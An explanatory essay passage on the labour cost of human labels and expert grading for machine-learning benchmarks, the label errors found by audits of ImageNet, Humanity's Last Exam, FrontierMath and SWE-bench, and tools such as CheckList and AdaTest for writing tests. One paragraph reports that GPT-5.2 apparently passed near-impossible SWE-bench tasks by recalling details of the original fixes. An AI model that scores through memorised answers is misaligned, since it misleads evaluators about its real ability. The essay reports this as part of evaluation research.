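*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest recent record of expert time. It tests language models on tasks from 44 occupations that involve producing documents, spreadsheets, slides and similar files. OpenAI, which ran the project, required task writers to have at least four years of experience, and they had 14 on average. The writers also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The 1,320 tasks then went through an average of five human reviews each.

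For a public subset of 220 tasks, the professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to produce each comparison answer, worth $361 at the median wage for each occupation. All 220 answers therefore represent about 1,480 hours and $79,000 of work. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, a task takes a couple of hours in APEX-Agents and several days in RLI, two other tests of this kind.

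A comparison answer does not settle whether a model's answer is good, because two good reports on the same question can look quite different. Another professional from the occupation has to read both, without being told which is which, and rank them. The first time a grader did this for a given task, it took 109 minutes on average, worth $86. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model do every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The budget for testing one model is then

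220 tasks × 3 attempts × 3 graders × 109 minutes = 215,820 minutes,

or about 3,600 hours. At $86 for each of the 1,980 gradings, the cost is about $170,000.

This budget probably includes too many hours, because graders should work faster when they return to a familiar task. At one hour per grading, the total would be 1,980 hours. The hourly price is probably too low, since Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people this experienced cost more than the median wage.

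Grading one model costs about twice as much as writing all the comparison answers, and graders must repeat most of that work for the next model. By contrast, a "cat" label on a photograph remains correct however many networks a team tests with it.

Written criteria, as in HealthBench, avoid the repetition but may capture less of what experts notice. *JudgmentBench* compares the two approaches on 30 legal tasks. Practising attorneys judged answers generated at three intended levels of quality, either by scoring them against a rubric or by choosing the better of two. The choices between pairs had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The rubric scores had a correlation of 0.150. Thirty tasks from one profession are a small basis for a general rule, but a team that switches to criteria because they are cheaper should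 check that the resulting scores separate good work from bad.

### What makes an answer expensive

The table applies the recorded times to 3,000 items, with one person working on each.

| Expected output | Time per item | Time for 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a photograph shows a named object | 1.13 seconds | 57 minutes |
| Listing the kinds of object in an everyday photograph | 36 seconds | 30 hours |
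| Choosing one of 1,000 names for a photograph | about 1 minute | 50 hours |
| Rough outlines of a street scene | up to 7 minutes | 350 hours |
| Detailed outlines of a street scene | over 1.5 hours | 4,500 hours |
| Comparing a piece of professional work with an expert's | 109 minutes | 5,450 hours |

Much of the increase comes from the number of parts in each expected output. A Cityscapes image contains about seven people and twelve vehicles on average. *Neglected Free Lunch* cites 80 seconds for drawing one outline. At that rate, outlining the people and vehicles would take about 25 minutes per image, not counting the buildings, trees and road signs.

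A better procedure can sometimes reduce the number of parts. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) describes a collection of everyday photographs with 91 kinds of object. Its creators rejected asking 91 yes-or-no questions about every image as "prohibitively expensive". They grouped the kinds, so that a worker who saw no animals could skip cats, dogs and the rest in one step. The 36 seconds in the table come from a later repeat of this grouped procedure.

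One GDPval grading costs about 27,000 times as much as having one worker look at an ImageNet photograph, mostly because it takes about 5,800 times as long. The hourly wage is less than five times as high ($47 against $10). Finding experts may be harder than paying them. Li's team hired more than 25,000 workers through a website, while OpenAI had to interview its professionals individually.

Repeated labelling multiplies all these figures. Eight workers listed the objects in each COCO image, which raises the time from 36 seconds to nearly five minutes. The repetition was probably necessary. *Neglected Free Lunch* reports that when one worker went through each image, that worker found only 62 per cent of the kinds of object on the original list. Eight workers would together miss fewer than 1 in 2,000 if their misses were independent, but the true figure must be higher because some objects,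 such as a small spoon in a dark corner, are hard for everyone to spot. In GDPval, two professionals who graded the same pair agreed 71 per cent of the time, so there is good reason to add a third grader.

A change in the task can also make finished labels inadequate. In 2012, the organisers of the ImageNet contest replaced 90 of the 1,000 categories with breeds of dog. A photograph labelled "dog" cannot be used to test whether a network recognises a Norfolk terrier until someone who knows the breeds relabels it. The organisers needed 13,500 validation and test images with the new labels, 150 for each breed. Good records can limit the work of relabelling. Cordts and colleagues stored each Cityscapes object as a separate outline so that later users could easily add finer classes. A team that wants to separate vans from cars, for example, has to rename the vans but not redraw them.

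### Cheaper labels with help from models

Models can now do part of this work. *Neglected Free Lunch* cites a labelling scheme in which a trained network proposes points in an image and a person confirms or rejects each one. Each click takes 0.8 seconds, which is 100 times faster than drawing an outline. But a click checks only one point rather than every pixel of the object, so a person would still have to check the edges for a test of exact boundaries.

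Rechecking existing labels is cheap as well. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), an algorithm picked out labels that looked wrong, and Mechanical Turk workers chose between the existing label, a model's suggestion, both, or neither. The researchers allowed five seconds per image and paid $7.20 an hour, or one cent per judgement. All their human checks together cost $1,623.29. At that price, the workers had limited expertise. They got an image of a camel spider wrong when the existing label was "tick" and the model's suggestion was "scorpion". A specialist in arachnids would have known that it was neither, but would have charged more.

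The check also covers only the images that the algorithm selects. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested whether models could find the wrong labels themselves. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for image classifiers, a human annotator judged 14 labels in the sample to be wrong, and two model judges together flagged only one of them. On another set, the models caught about 65 per cent of the wrong labels, after a correction for the annotator's own mistakes. Fourteen labels and one annotator are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a model's report of no wrong labels cannot replace a human check on difficult images.

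For long texts, automatic grading offers the largest savings because human grading is so expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to compare GDPval answers. It agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, close to the 71 per cent agreement between humans. They still recommend human graders, and they do not provide automatic grades for every task. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026) had experts judge over 7,000 pairs of a model's response and one criterion. They then built model judges that they say reduce the cost of evaluation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They had to correct for the known tendency of models to favour their own answers.

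In each of these projects, people first produced judgements that the researchers could check the automatic grader against. This can take much less work than grading everything. Checking a grader on 200 GDPval comparisons, with one expert each, would take about 360 hours and $17,000, a tenth of the full budget. Researchers would need to repeat the check from time to time, because a grader that agrees with experts about today's models may not agree with them when a new model makes subtler mistakes.

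Automatic graders are harder to rely on for catching rare, serious errors. Experts reviewed the GDPval answers on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and rated about 3 per cent of them as catastrophic, for instance because the advice could cause physical harm. An automatic grader could miss most of these and still match the experts' overall preferences. To show by human judgement alone that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a model's answers were catastrophic, a company would need about 3,000 gradings with no catastrophic answer among them. With only one expert grading each answer, this would take 5,450 hours and cost $258,000.

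### What published costs leave out

Research teams publish only the labour and payment figures they happen to have recorded and are willing to share. Cordts and colleagues report hours but not pay. Patwardhan and colleagues say they compensated their experts well, but their dollar figures come from national wage statistics. Even the detailed accounts in *Neglected Free Lunch* cover only one pass through ImageNet, and they leave out the time spent on the 1,145 of 14,681 completed batches that the researchers rejected.

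Figures for the money spent before labelling starts are even harder to find. Cordts and colleagues drove through 50 cities over several months to record their scenes. Someone also has to write instructions, build the labelling software, run trials and train annotators, and a price per image rarely includes any of this.

The projects with published records are also unrepresentative. A team that abandoned a test because the labels cost too much would have little reason to write a paper about it, so the record probably makes labelling look cheaper than it is. Public test sets bias the record in the other direction, because their builders want labels that hundreds of other researchers will trust, while a company testing its own product may accept rougher ones.

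None of these projects labelled executable files, the example Pei and colleagues based their complaint on. The 20 minutes per file assumed earlier is within the range recorded for other expert work, but these records cannot confirm it.

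## How often human expected outputs turn out wrong

Even a careful person can supply a wrong expected output. The test then fails a correct network or passes one that makes the same mistake. Since 2021, researchers have rechecked several well-known test sets and reported faults in from 0.15 per cent of items (handwritten digits) to about 46 per cent (difficult academic questions). These percentages are hard to compare because the researchers chose items to recheck in different ways and counted different things as faults.

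### How an audit works

Rechecking every label in a large test set takes about as much work as labelling it again, so auditors usually start by flagging suspicious items. For example, they flag an image labelled "cheetah" if a trained network classifies it as a tiger with high confidence. People then review the flagged items and decide which labels are wrong.

The share of flagged items that turn out wrong is not the error rate of the whole set, because the auditors picked those items for looking wrong. Dividing the confirmed errors by the size of the whole set gives only a minimum, since some unflagged labels will be wrong too. To estimate the full rate, people must also check a random sample of the unflagged items. If auditors flag a share *s* of the set, and people find errors in a share *e*₁ of the flagged items and *e*₂ of the unflagged ones, the overall rate is

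*s* *e*₁ + (1 − *s*) *e*₂.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for label errors in the 50,000 ImageNet photographs that researchers commonly use for testing. They flagged 5,440 photographs, and paid workers confirmed errors in 2,916 of them, which is 54 per cent of the flagged photographs and 6 per cent of the set. Experts then examined one unflagged photograph from each of the 1,000 categories, and one flagged photograph from every category that had any. They found errors in 41 per cent of the flagged photographs and 16 per cent of the unflagged ones. Applying the 16 per cent rate to the unflagged 89 per cent of the set adds about 14 percentage points to the 6 per cent that workers confirmed. This brings the estimated error rate for the whole set to about 20 per cent, which means that checking only the flagged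 photographs missed more than two thirds of the estimated errors.

Many of these labels are incomplete rather than false. In more than half of the faulty unflagged photographs, the experts saw both the object in the existing label and the one the network suggested. They would have replaced the label with the network's suggestion in only 3 per cent of the unflagged photographs. If a picture of a desk is labelled "keyboard" but also shows a mouse, a network that answers "mouse" is right, but the test counts the answer as a failure.

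### Ten widely used test sets

Northcutt and colleagues audited nine other test sets without the expert check of unflagged items. Five workers judged each flagged item, and the researchers counted its label as an error if fewer than three workers supported it. For AudioSet, they report only the total number of errors. Because QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews are very large, workers checked only a sample of their flagged items, and the researchers extrapolated from the results.

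| Test set | Contents | Labels in error | Errors for which most workers agreed on the network's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 categories | 0.54% | 33% |
| 20news | Messages from discussion groups | 1.09% | 27% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% | Not reported |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs, 256 categories | 1.54% | 48% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% | 24% |
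| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% | 41% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 categories | 5.83% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 categories | 5.85% | 54% |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 10.12% | 56% |

The average error rate is 3.3 per cent. This is a minimum, because the researchers checked only flagged items, but it includes many items with no clear answer. Workers agreed on the opposite label for only 24 per cent of the film reviews counted as errors, or 0.7 per cent of all the reviews. For the other 76 per cent, they could not agree whether the writer had liked the film.

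### Slips and lack of expertise

Some errors are slips, in which a person who knows the answer enters the wrong one. Repeated labelling removes most of these. If three people label an item in a two-class task, and each independently slips 3 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³, or about 0.26 per cent.

A vote does not help when most of the labellers lack the same knowledge. The experts who reviewed ImageNet spent an average of 67 seconds on each image and looked up unfamiliar categories, while the paid workers spent five seconds. The experts rejected both the existing label and the network's suggestion for 10.6 per cent of the flagged images, compared with 6.4 per cent for the workers. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the experts knew of a better label than the two offered.

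Lack of expertise is a bigger problem in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions for testing language models. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions and answers for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers with graduate degrees then rated the questions, but they did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

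The selection procedure also favoured wrong answers. The organisers wanted questions that current models could not solve, so they accepted a question with an exact answer only if no model's output matched the contributor's answer. If that answer was wrong, a model that solved the problem correctly would be counted as failing. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions for human review. Suppose each attempt was a separate question and 5 per cent of the contributors' answers, or 3,500, were wrong. Nearly all of the questions with wrong answers would pass the model test, and they would make up about 27 per cent of those that reached the reviewers.

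FutureHouse, a research organisation, used human reviewers and AI tools to audit the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that about 29 per cent had answers that were incorrect or misleading given the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

Phan and colleagues dispute how such audits count errors. They had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, let the question writers respond, and found disagreement on about 18 per cent. Counting a question as faulty whenever a single expert objected raised the figure to 25 per cent, close to FutureHouse's. In several cases, one reviewer knew something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. For the whole exam, they audited 300 questions, removed or revised questions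 with similar problems, and audited another 300. Their final estimate of expert disagreement was 15.4 per cent.

The reply accounts for much of the gap between the two estimates, but 18 per cent is still nearly one question in five. Phan and colleagues also say that some answers come from the contributors' own experiments and are hard for outsiders to verify. Such an answer may well be correct, but it is a poor expected output because, when a model gives a different answer, outsiders can't easily tell which of the two is wrong.

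Many of the problems in FrontierMath, a set that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, turned out to be faulty, even though mathematics should leave less room for dispute. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carries a notice from May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June, after human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent in total. Among the 50 hardest problems, it corrected 12 and removed seven.

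The 42 per cent is a share of the whole set, not just of flagged items. It does not mean that 42 per cent of the answers were wrong, because a badly stated question also needs correcting. In problems this long, slips are also hard to tell apart from lack of expertise, since another specialist may need hours to find either in a solution.

### Questions with several defensible answers

Two competent people can give different answers to the same question without either having made a mistake. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, recorded such differences in CIFAR-10H, a dataset containing the full distribution of labels that people gave each photograph in the CIFAR-10 test set. They found that the image classifiers of the time did not show similar uncertainty unless trained on these distributions.

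Suppose 60 per cent of people say that a blurred picture shows a cat and 40 per cent say a dog. Two people chosen at random will disagree 48 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among three will produce "dog" 35 per cent of the time. With 1,000 voters, "cat" would almost certainly win, but "dog" would still be a reasonable answer. A tester who has only the label "cat" will count "dog" as a misbehaviour, while one who has the full distribution can accept both answers, leave the picture out, or check whether the network's own probabilities are close to 60 and 40.

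The same difficulty arises with expert questions. Phan and colleagues say that some contributors to Humanity's Last Exam wrote multiple-choice questions that ask for the most plausible option, because research questions rarely have one perfect answer. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked all 2,500 questions and could not settle 689 (28 per cent). Some depended on unusual assumptions, and experts disagreed about others. The team lacked the expertise to judge some of the rest, so the 689 cannot all be counted as ambiguous.

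### Checks that reject correct solutions

Many different programs can solve the same problem, so tests of programming ability rarely have a single expected output, and the oracle is usually a set of automatic checks. SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies have used widely, contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a fault and the surrounding code, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden checks taken from the project's own repair of the fault.

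OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description had not requested. One task described one problem, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

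The 82 tasks with faulty checks are 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 tasks, not 59.4 per cent as The Decoder reported. The 16 per cent is a minimum, because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. Those probably contain few checks that reject correct solutions, since o3 passed them consistently, but they may contain checks that accept incorrect ones.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited that as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken, or 27 per cent of all the public tasks. Human engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken, or 34 per cent. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 per cent. The other 445 tasks did not receive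 this closer review, so they may contain more faults.

The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the public tasks. If 30 per cent of the tasks rejected every correct solution, no model could pass much more than 70 per cent, so models must be passing many of the broken ones. Some of those have checks that accept incomplete solutions. Models may also remember the original solutions from their training data. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the checks required but the description did not. It also mentioned the software version that introduced the parameter. Faulty checks can therefore give a model that has seen the answer a higher score than one that is better at programming.

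### What wrong answers do to a measured failure rate

Consider a network that sorts emails into spam and not spam. Suppose it is wrong about 2 per cent of them, the test labels are wrong for 3 per cent, and the two kinds of error are independent. Because there are only two classes, an output appears wrong when either the network or the label is wrong, but not when both are:

0.02 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.0488.

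In a test of 10,000 emails, 488 outputs (4.9 per cent) appear wrong. Of these, 194 are real failures and 294, or about 60 per cent, are label errors. In another six cases, the network and the label are both wrong and agree, so these real failures pass the test.

The table keeps the label errors at 3 per cent and varies the quality of the network.

| True failure rate | Outputs that appear wrong | Share of these that are label errors |
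|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.8% | 11% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 22% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 37% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 60% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 97% |

Improving a network reduces its real failures but not the number of wrong labels. If a developer halves the true failure rate from 2 to 1 per cent, the apparent rate falls by only about a fifth. With this many wrong labels, the zero-failure rule is unusable without further checking.

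A tester who knows the label error rate *e* can correct for it. If *a* is the apparent failure rate, the true rate is

(*a* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

In the spam example, this formula gives the correct failure rate of 2 per cent. If the tester believed that 2 per cent of the labels were wrong, it would give 3 per cent, and if she believed that 4 per cent were wrong, it would give about 1 per cent. Audits of Humanity's Last Exam disagree by ten percentage points, which makes them much too imprecise to use in this formula.

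It is usually better to recheck the apparent failures. In the spam example, the tester would check only 488 emails instead of 10,000 and find 194 of the 200 real failures. She would miss more if the network tended to make the same mistakes as the labellers, which is likely when the same kind of people labelled the training data.

Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this among 34 ImageNet classifiers. On the photographs for which most workers had agreed on a new label, NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the new ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Part of this reversal may come from the method, because the researchers used ResNet-50, a network similar to ResNet-18, to flag the photographs and suggest the new labels. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking on the full test set, where these photographs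 are a small minority. But Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of such photographs rose from 2.9 to about 9 per cent.

By the time OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, scores were high enough for its faults to matter. In the preceding six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. A model that solved every sound task and failed all 82 faulty ones would score about 84 per cent. A model that scores 80.9 per cent fails about 96 tasks, and faulty checks could explain up to 82 of those failures. For a model that fails 300 tasks, they could explain at most about a quarter.

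### What expert review has repaired

After Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, models scored higher but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page on a news aggregator. The faulty version therefore understated how many such problems models could solve, but a developer using it to compare two models would have reached much the same conclusion.

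The repair of Humanity's Last Exam was less complete. Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, which develops its own language models, kept 668 questions unchanged and revised another 1,143, or about 46 per cent of the exam. Two independent groups of experts proposed repairs, and a third group chose between them. The number of wrong answers may be lower than 1,143, because ten of the team's 19 types of fault concern the explanation that accompanies an answer. Eight language models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original question or answer was faulty.

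Gains this large on the faulty questions suggest that most of the repairs were genuine, but they may overstate the improvement. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and used the results as evidence of whether the official answer was correct. Human experts made the final decisions, but this procedure could still have favoured answers that models tend to give.

Expert review can also miss many faults. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers examine each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept the 500 that became SWE-bench Verified. The 82 faulty tasks in the later audit had all passed that review. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models. This would avoid reusing tests written for old code fixes but would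 require more expert labour.

OpenAI says that AI agents can now examine task descriptions, checks and attempted solutions at a depth that used to be too costly on a large scale. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, however, the agents found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, and the gap was largest for checks that were too lenient. Engineers judged lenient checks to be the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the public tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents. Testers who recheck only apparent failures will also miss this fault, because an incomplete solution that passes looks like a success.

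## Experiments on what hand-written and held-out tests miss

A test set can miss failures even when all its labels are correct. Researchers have studied this by giving specially made inputs to networks that had scored well on held-out data. They have also counted the failures people find when they write tests with different kinds of help.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do about equally well on held-out data. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs of the same program on the same data produce different networks. These may behave alike on the held-out set but differently on other inputs.

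D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights, to see how much the resulting networks differed. They gave all 50 networks several stress tests, sets of inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. Some tests used ImageNet photographs with artificial damage, such as pixelation, at the highest severity. Another, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

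| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The 50 networks score almost the same on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, a network two standard deviations above the mean gets about 24.5 per cent right, compared with about 14.9 per cent for a network two standard deviations below. Their scores on ordinary photographs do not reliably predict their scores on damaged ones, partly because the ordinary scores hardly differ.

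All 50 networks do badly on pixelated images, and a team could discover this by testing any one of them. But accuracy on these images also varies between networks, so the result for one network may not hold for its replacement, even if the team retrains with the same program and data and gets the same held-out score.

The spread on these badly pixelated images may matter little in practice, since few products will receive anything like them. On ObjectNet, the standard deviation was only about twice as large as on ordinary photographs. Individual answers differed more than the averages suggest. On average, a pair of networks disagreed on the labels of 51 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25 per cent of ordinary photographs from the same categories. Some of this disagreement follows from a high error rate, since two networks that both miss the right label can choose different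 wrong ones.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in systems closer to real use. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on these images than on the standard test set. They also trained 100 versions of a language network to identify which of two people a pronoun refers to. All 100 scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent on the standard test, but they differed in how far they relied on stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a network's gender associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The evidence was weaker for a network that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy varied between versions for several skin types, but chance could easily explain the variation for all but one.

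Held-out sets can also fail because the training data contain a misleading clue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. If the held-out images carry the same marks, the network scores well on them for the wrong reason. Unlike the variation between the 50 image classifiers, this flaw should appear in every network trained on those images, and labelling more of the same images would not expose it.

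The held-out sets gave no indication that cameras, pixelation or occupations would matter, so somebody had to think of them first.

### From one sentence to a thousand test cases

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and a free program for writing tests of language software. Testers start from a list of general capabilities, such as handling negation, names, typing errors and the order of events, and write tests for each.

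Suppose a tester wants to know whether a program that rates the sentiment of reviews understands negation. She begins with one test case, "I didn't love the food", with "negative" as its expected output. Next she replaces the parts that could vary with slots:

I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.

She then lists what can go in each slot. The negations might be "didn't" and "can't say I", the positive verbs "love" and "like", and the things "food", "flight" and "service". The program generates every combination, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. Ten entries in each slot would give 1,000. Every sentence should count as negative, so she supplies a single expected output, and the program reports how often the network's output differs from it.

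CheckList can also suggest entries for the slots. When Ribeiro and colleagues gave a language model the sentence "I really … the flight", its suggestions included "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester has to remove "regret", because "I didn't regret the flight" is not a complaint. Otherwise, every sentence with that verb will have the wrong expected output.

In 2019, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4 per cent of the cases in a negation test of this kind. Like other hand-picked tests, this one cannot measure how often the service misread real reviews, but it shows that the service had trouble with a very common construction.

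Testers can also use real text without labelling it, because the oracle can be a rule about how two outputs should relate. Changing the name of a city in a tweet about an airline should not change the tweet's sentiment, but it changed the Google service's output in 20.8 per cent of cases. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive, but the score rose noticeably in 34.6 per cent of cases.

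Ribeiro and colleagues compared one of their hand-written tests of negation with held-out data. BERT, a research network they had trained on film reviews, correctly classified 91.5 per cent of the held-out reviews that contained a negation, but failed 84.8 per cent of hand-written cases such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The change of subject from films to aircraft probably does not explain these failures, because BERT made no mistakes on simple sentences such as "I despised that aircraft". Long reviews usually contain other clues to the writer's opinion, so a network can often classify them correctly even if it mishandles the negation.

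### How much a list of headings helps

A template can generate many test cases from one idea, but a person has to come up with the idea first. To find out what helps people do this, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people with experience of language software, eight from industry and ten from universities. Each had two hours, including instructions, to test a version of BERT that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Six people worked unaided, six received short descriptions of CheckList's capabilities, and six received both the descriptions and the template tools.

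The participants rated the severity of each failure from 1 to 5. The table counts a test as finding a bug if the participant who wrote it rated the failure at least 3, meaning that the problem was worth investigating and fixing.

| Average per person | Unaided | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Test cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
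| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities accounted for most of the increase in bugs found, raising the average from 2.2 to 5.5 per person, even though people with the list wrote slightly fewer cases per test than people without it. Adding templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could be due to chance with only six people in each group. In this experiment, a shortage of ideas held back people working alone more than the labour of typing out examples did.

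The unaided group tested mainly typing errors, vocabulary and synonyms, and left out whole areas, such as the order of events, that people with the list covered. Nobody knows how many bugs the network had in total, so the share that each group missed can't be calculated. Participants also judged the severity of their own findings, but someone who had written no tests rated the same bugs and reached nearly identical totals.

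Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment service. The team already had tests for negation and emojis, and added new examples whenever staff or customers found a bug. Using the list, team members thought of about 30 tests and had time to build about 20. They found many bugs they had not known about, including some in capabilities they had already tested. The study had no comparison group, so any five hours of concentrated testing might have revealed some of these bugs.

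### When a language model proposes the tests

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) automates more of the test writing. Its program, AdaTest, puts about seven existing tests on a topic in a prompt to the language model GPT-3, which typically generates 25 to 150 new ones. AdaTest runs these on the network under test and displays those that the network fails or nearly fails. A person accepts the valid ones, and AdaTest uses them as examples in the next round.

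Repeating the process moves the tests towards the network's weak points. In one session, which never required the person to compose a sentence, a sentiment network's confidence that the text was positive started at 0 per cent for "This is not good". It rose to 28 per cent for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and 94 per cent for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

She still had to judge whether each suggestion was valid. For instance, AdaTest generated "I am tired of being silenced" as a sentence that a network should not classify as negative, and a user rejected it because the sentence is plainly negative. AdaTest therefore reduces the work of inventing inputs much more than the work of deciding the right answers.

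Ten people with a background in machine learning each completed eight tasks of eight minutes, some with AdaTest and some with CheckList. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates, which Ribeiro and Lundberg removed. CheckList did better in only one of the 80 combinations of person and task, by a single test. The short sessions probably favoured AdaTest, because a CheckList template takes time to set up and then yields many cases at once. But CheckList is a demanding comparison, since people using it had already done much better than people working without it.

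Ribeiro and Lundberg also asked 24 people with no technical background to find acceptable political statements that Perspective, a service used to moderate online comments, would wrongly rate as toxic. The participants first wrote their own statements for five minutes in an interface that showed the rating after every keystroke. They then used AdaTest for ten minutes and found about ten times as many failures per minute.

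Participants always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain some of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for at most a factor of 2.5, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as productive.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to photographs. Because people cannot type a photograph, the tester describes a group of images in words, and the program retrieves matching ones from a collection of billions for a person to label. The method can find unusual scenes that are missing from the team's own data, if someone has already photographed them.

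### Why people's tests cluster

Hand-written tests miss failures partly because people start from the ones they already know about. The Microsoft team added examples to its tests after each bug, which is a sensible way to make sure fixes last. But tests collected this way cover old problems thoroughly and may do little to detect new ones.

Writers also repeat their own phrasings. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked a bilingual speaker to find gender errors in a commercial translation system, first by writing sentences and then with AdaTest. The hand-written sentences combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, and all were about family members and professions, such as "My mom is a doctor". With AdaTest, the bugs alone involved 30 subjects and 27 predicates, including "The woman with the red dress is my best friend". The speaker found four bugs by hand and 32 with AdaTest. This was one person working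 for 20 minutes, but the hand-written set was strikingly narrow given that the speaker could see the system's output while writing.

Templates can have the same weakness on a larger scale. Microsoft's sentiment service had failed on only 4 per cent of the clearly positive sentences in a CheckList test, but participants using AdaTest found many failures in the same topic. For example, the service correctly classified "I really liked this place" as positive but classified "I really like this place" as neutral. A template containing only past-tense verbs could produce thousands of sentences without revealing this error.

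People also seem likely to stop testing once they have confirmed a suspicion, but none of these experiments measured this. The nearest evidence comes from a software team building a network to recognise tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had found that the network mislabelled sentences about waiting as tasks, and believed it had fixed the fault. An hour of testing with AdaTest showed that the network still made this mistake with "John will wait for the decision". The team may have stopped testing too early, or it may have tested the fix carefully but with sentences that were too similar.

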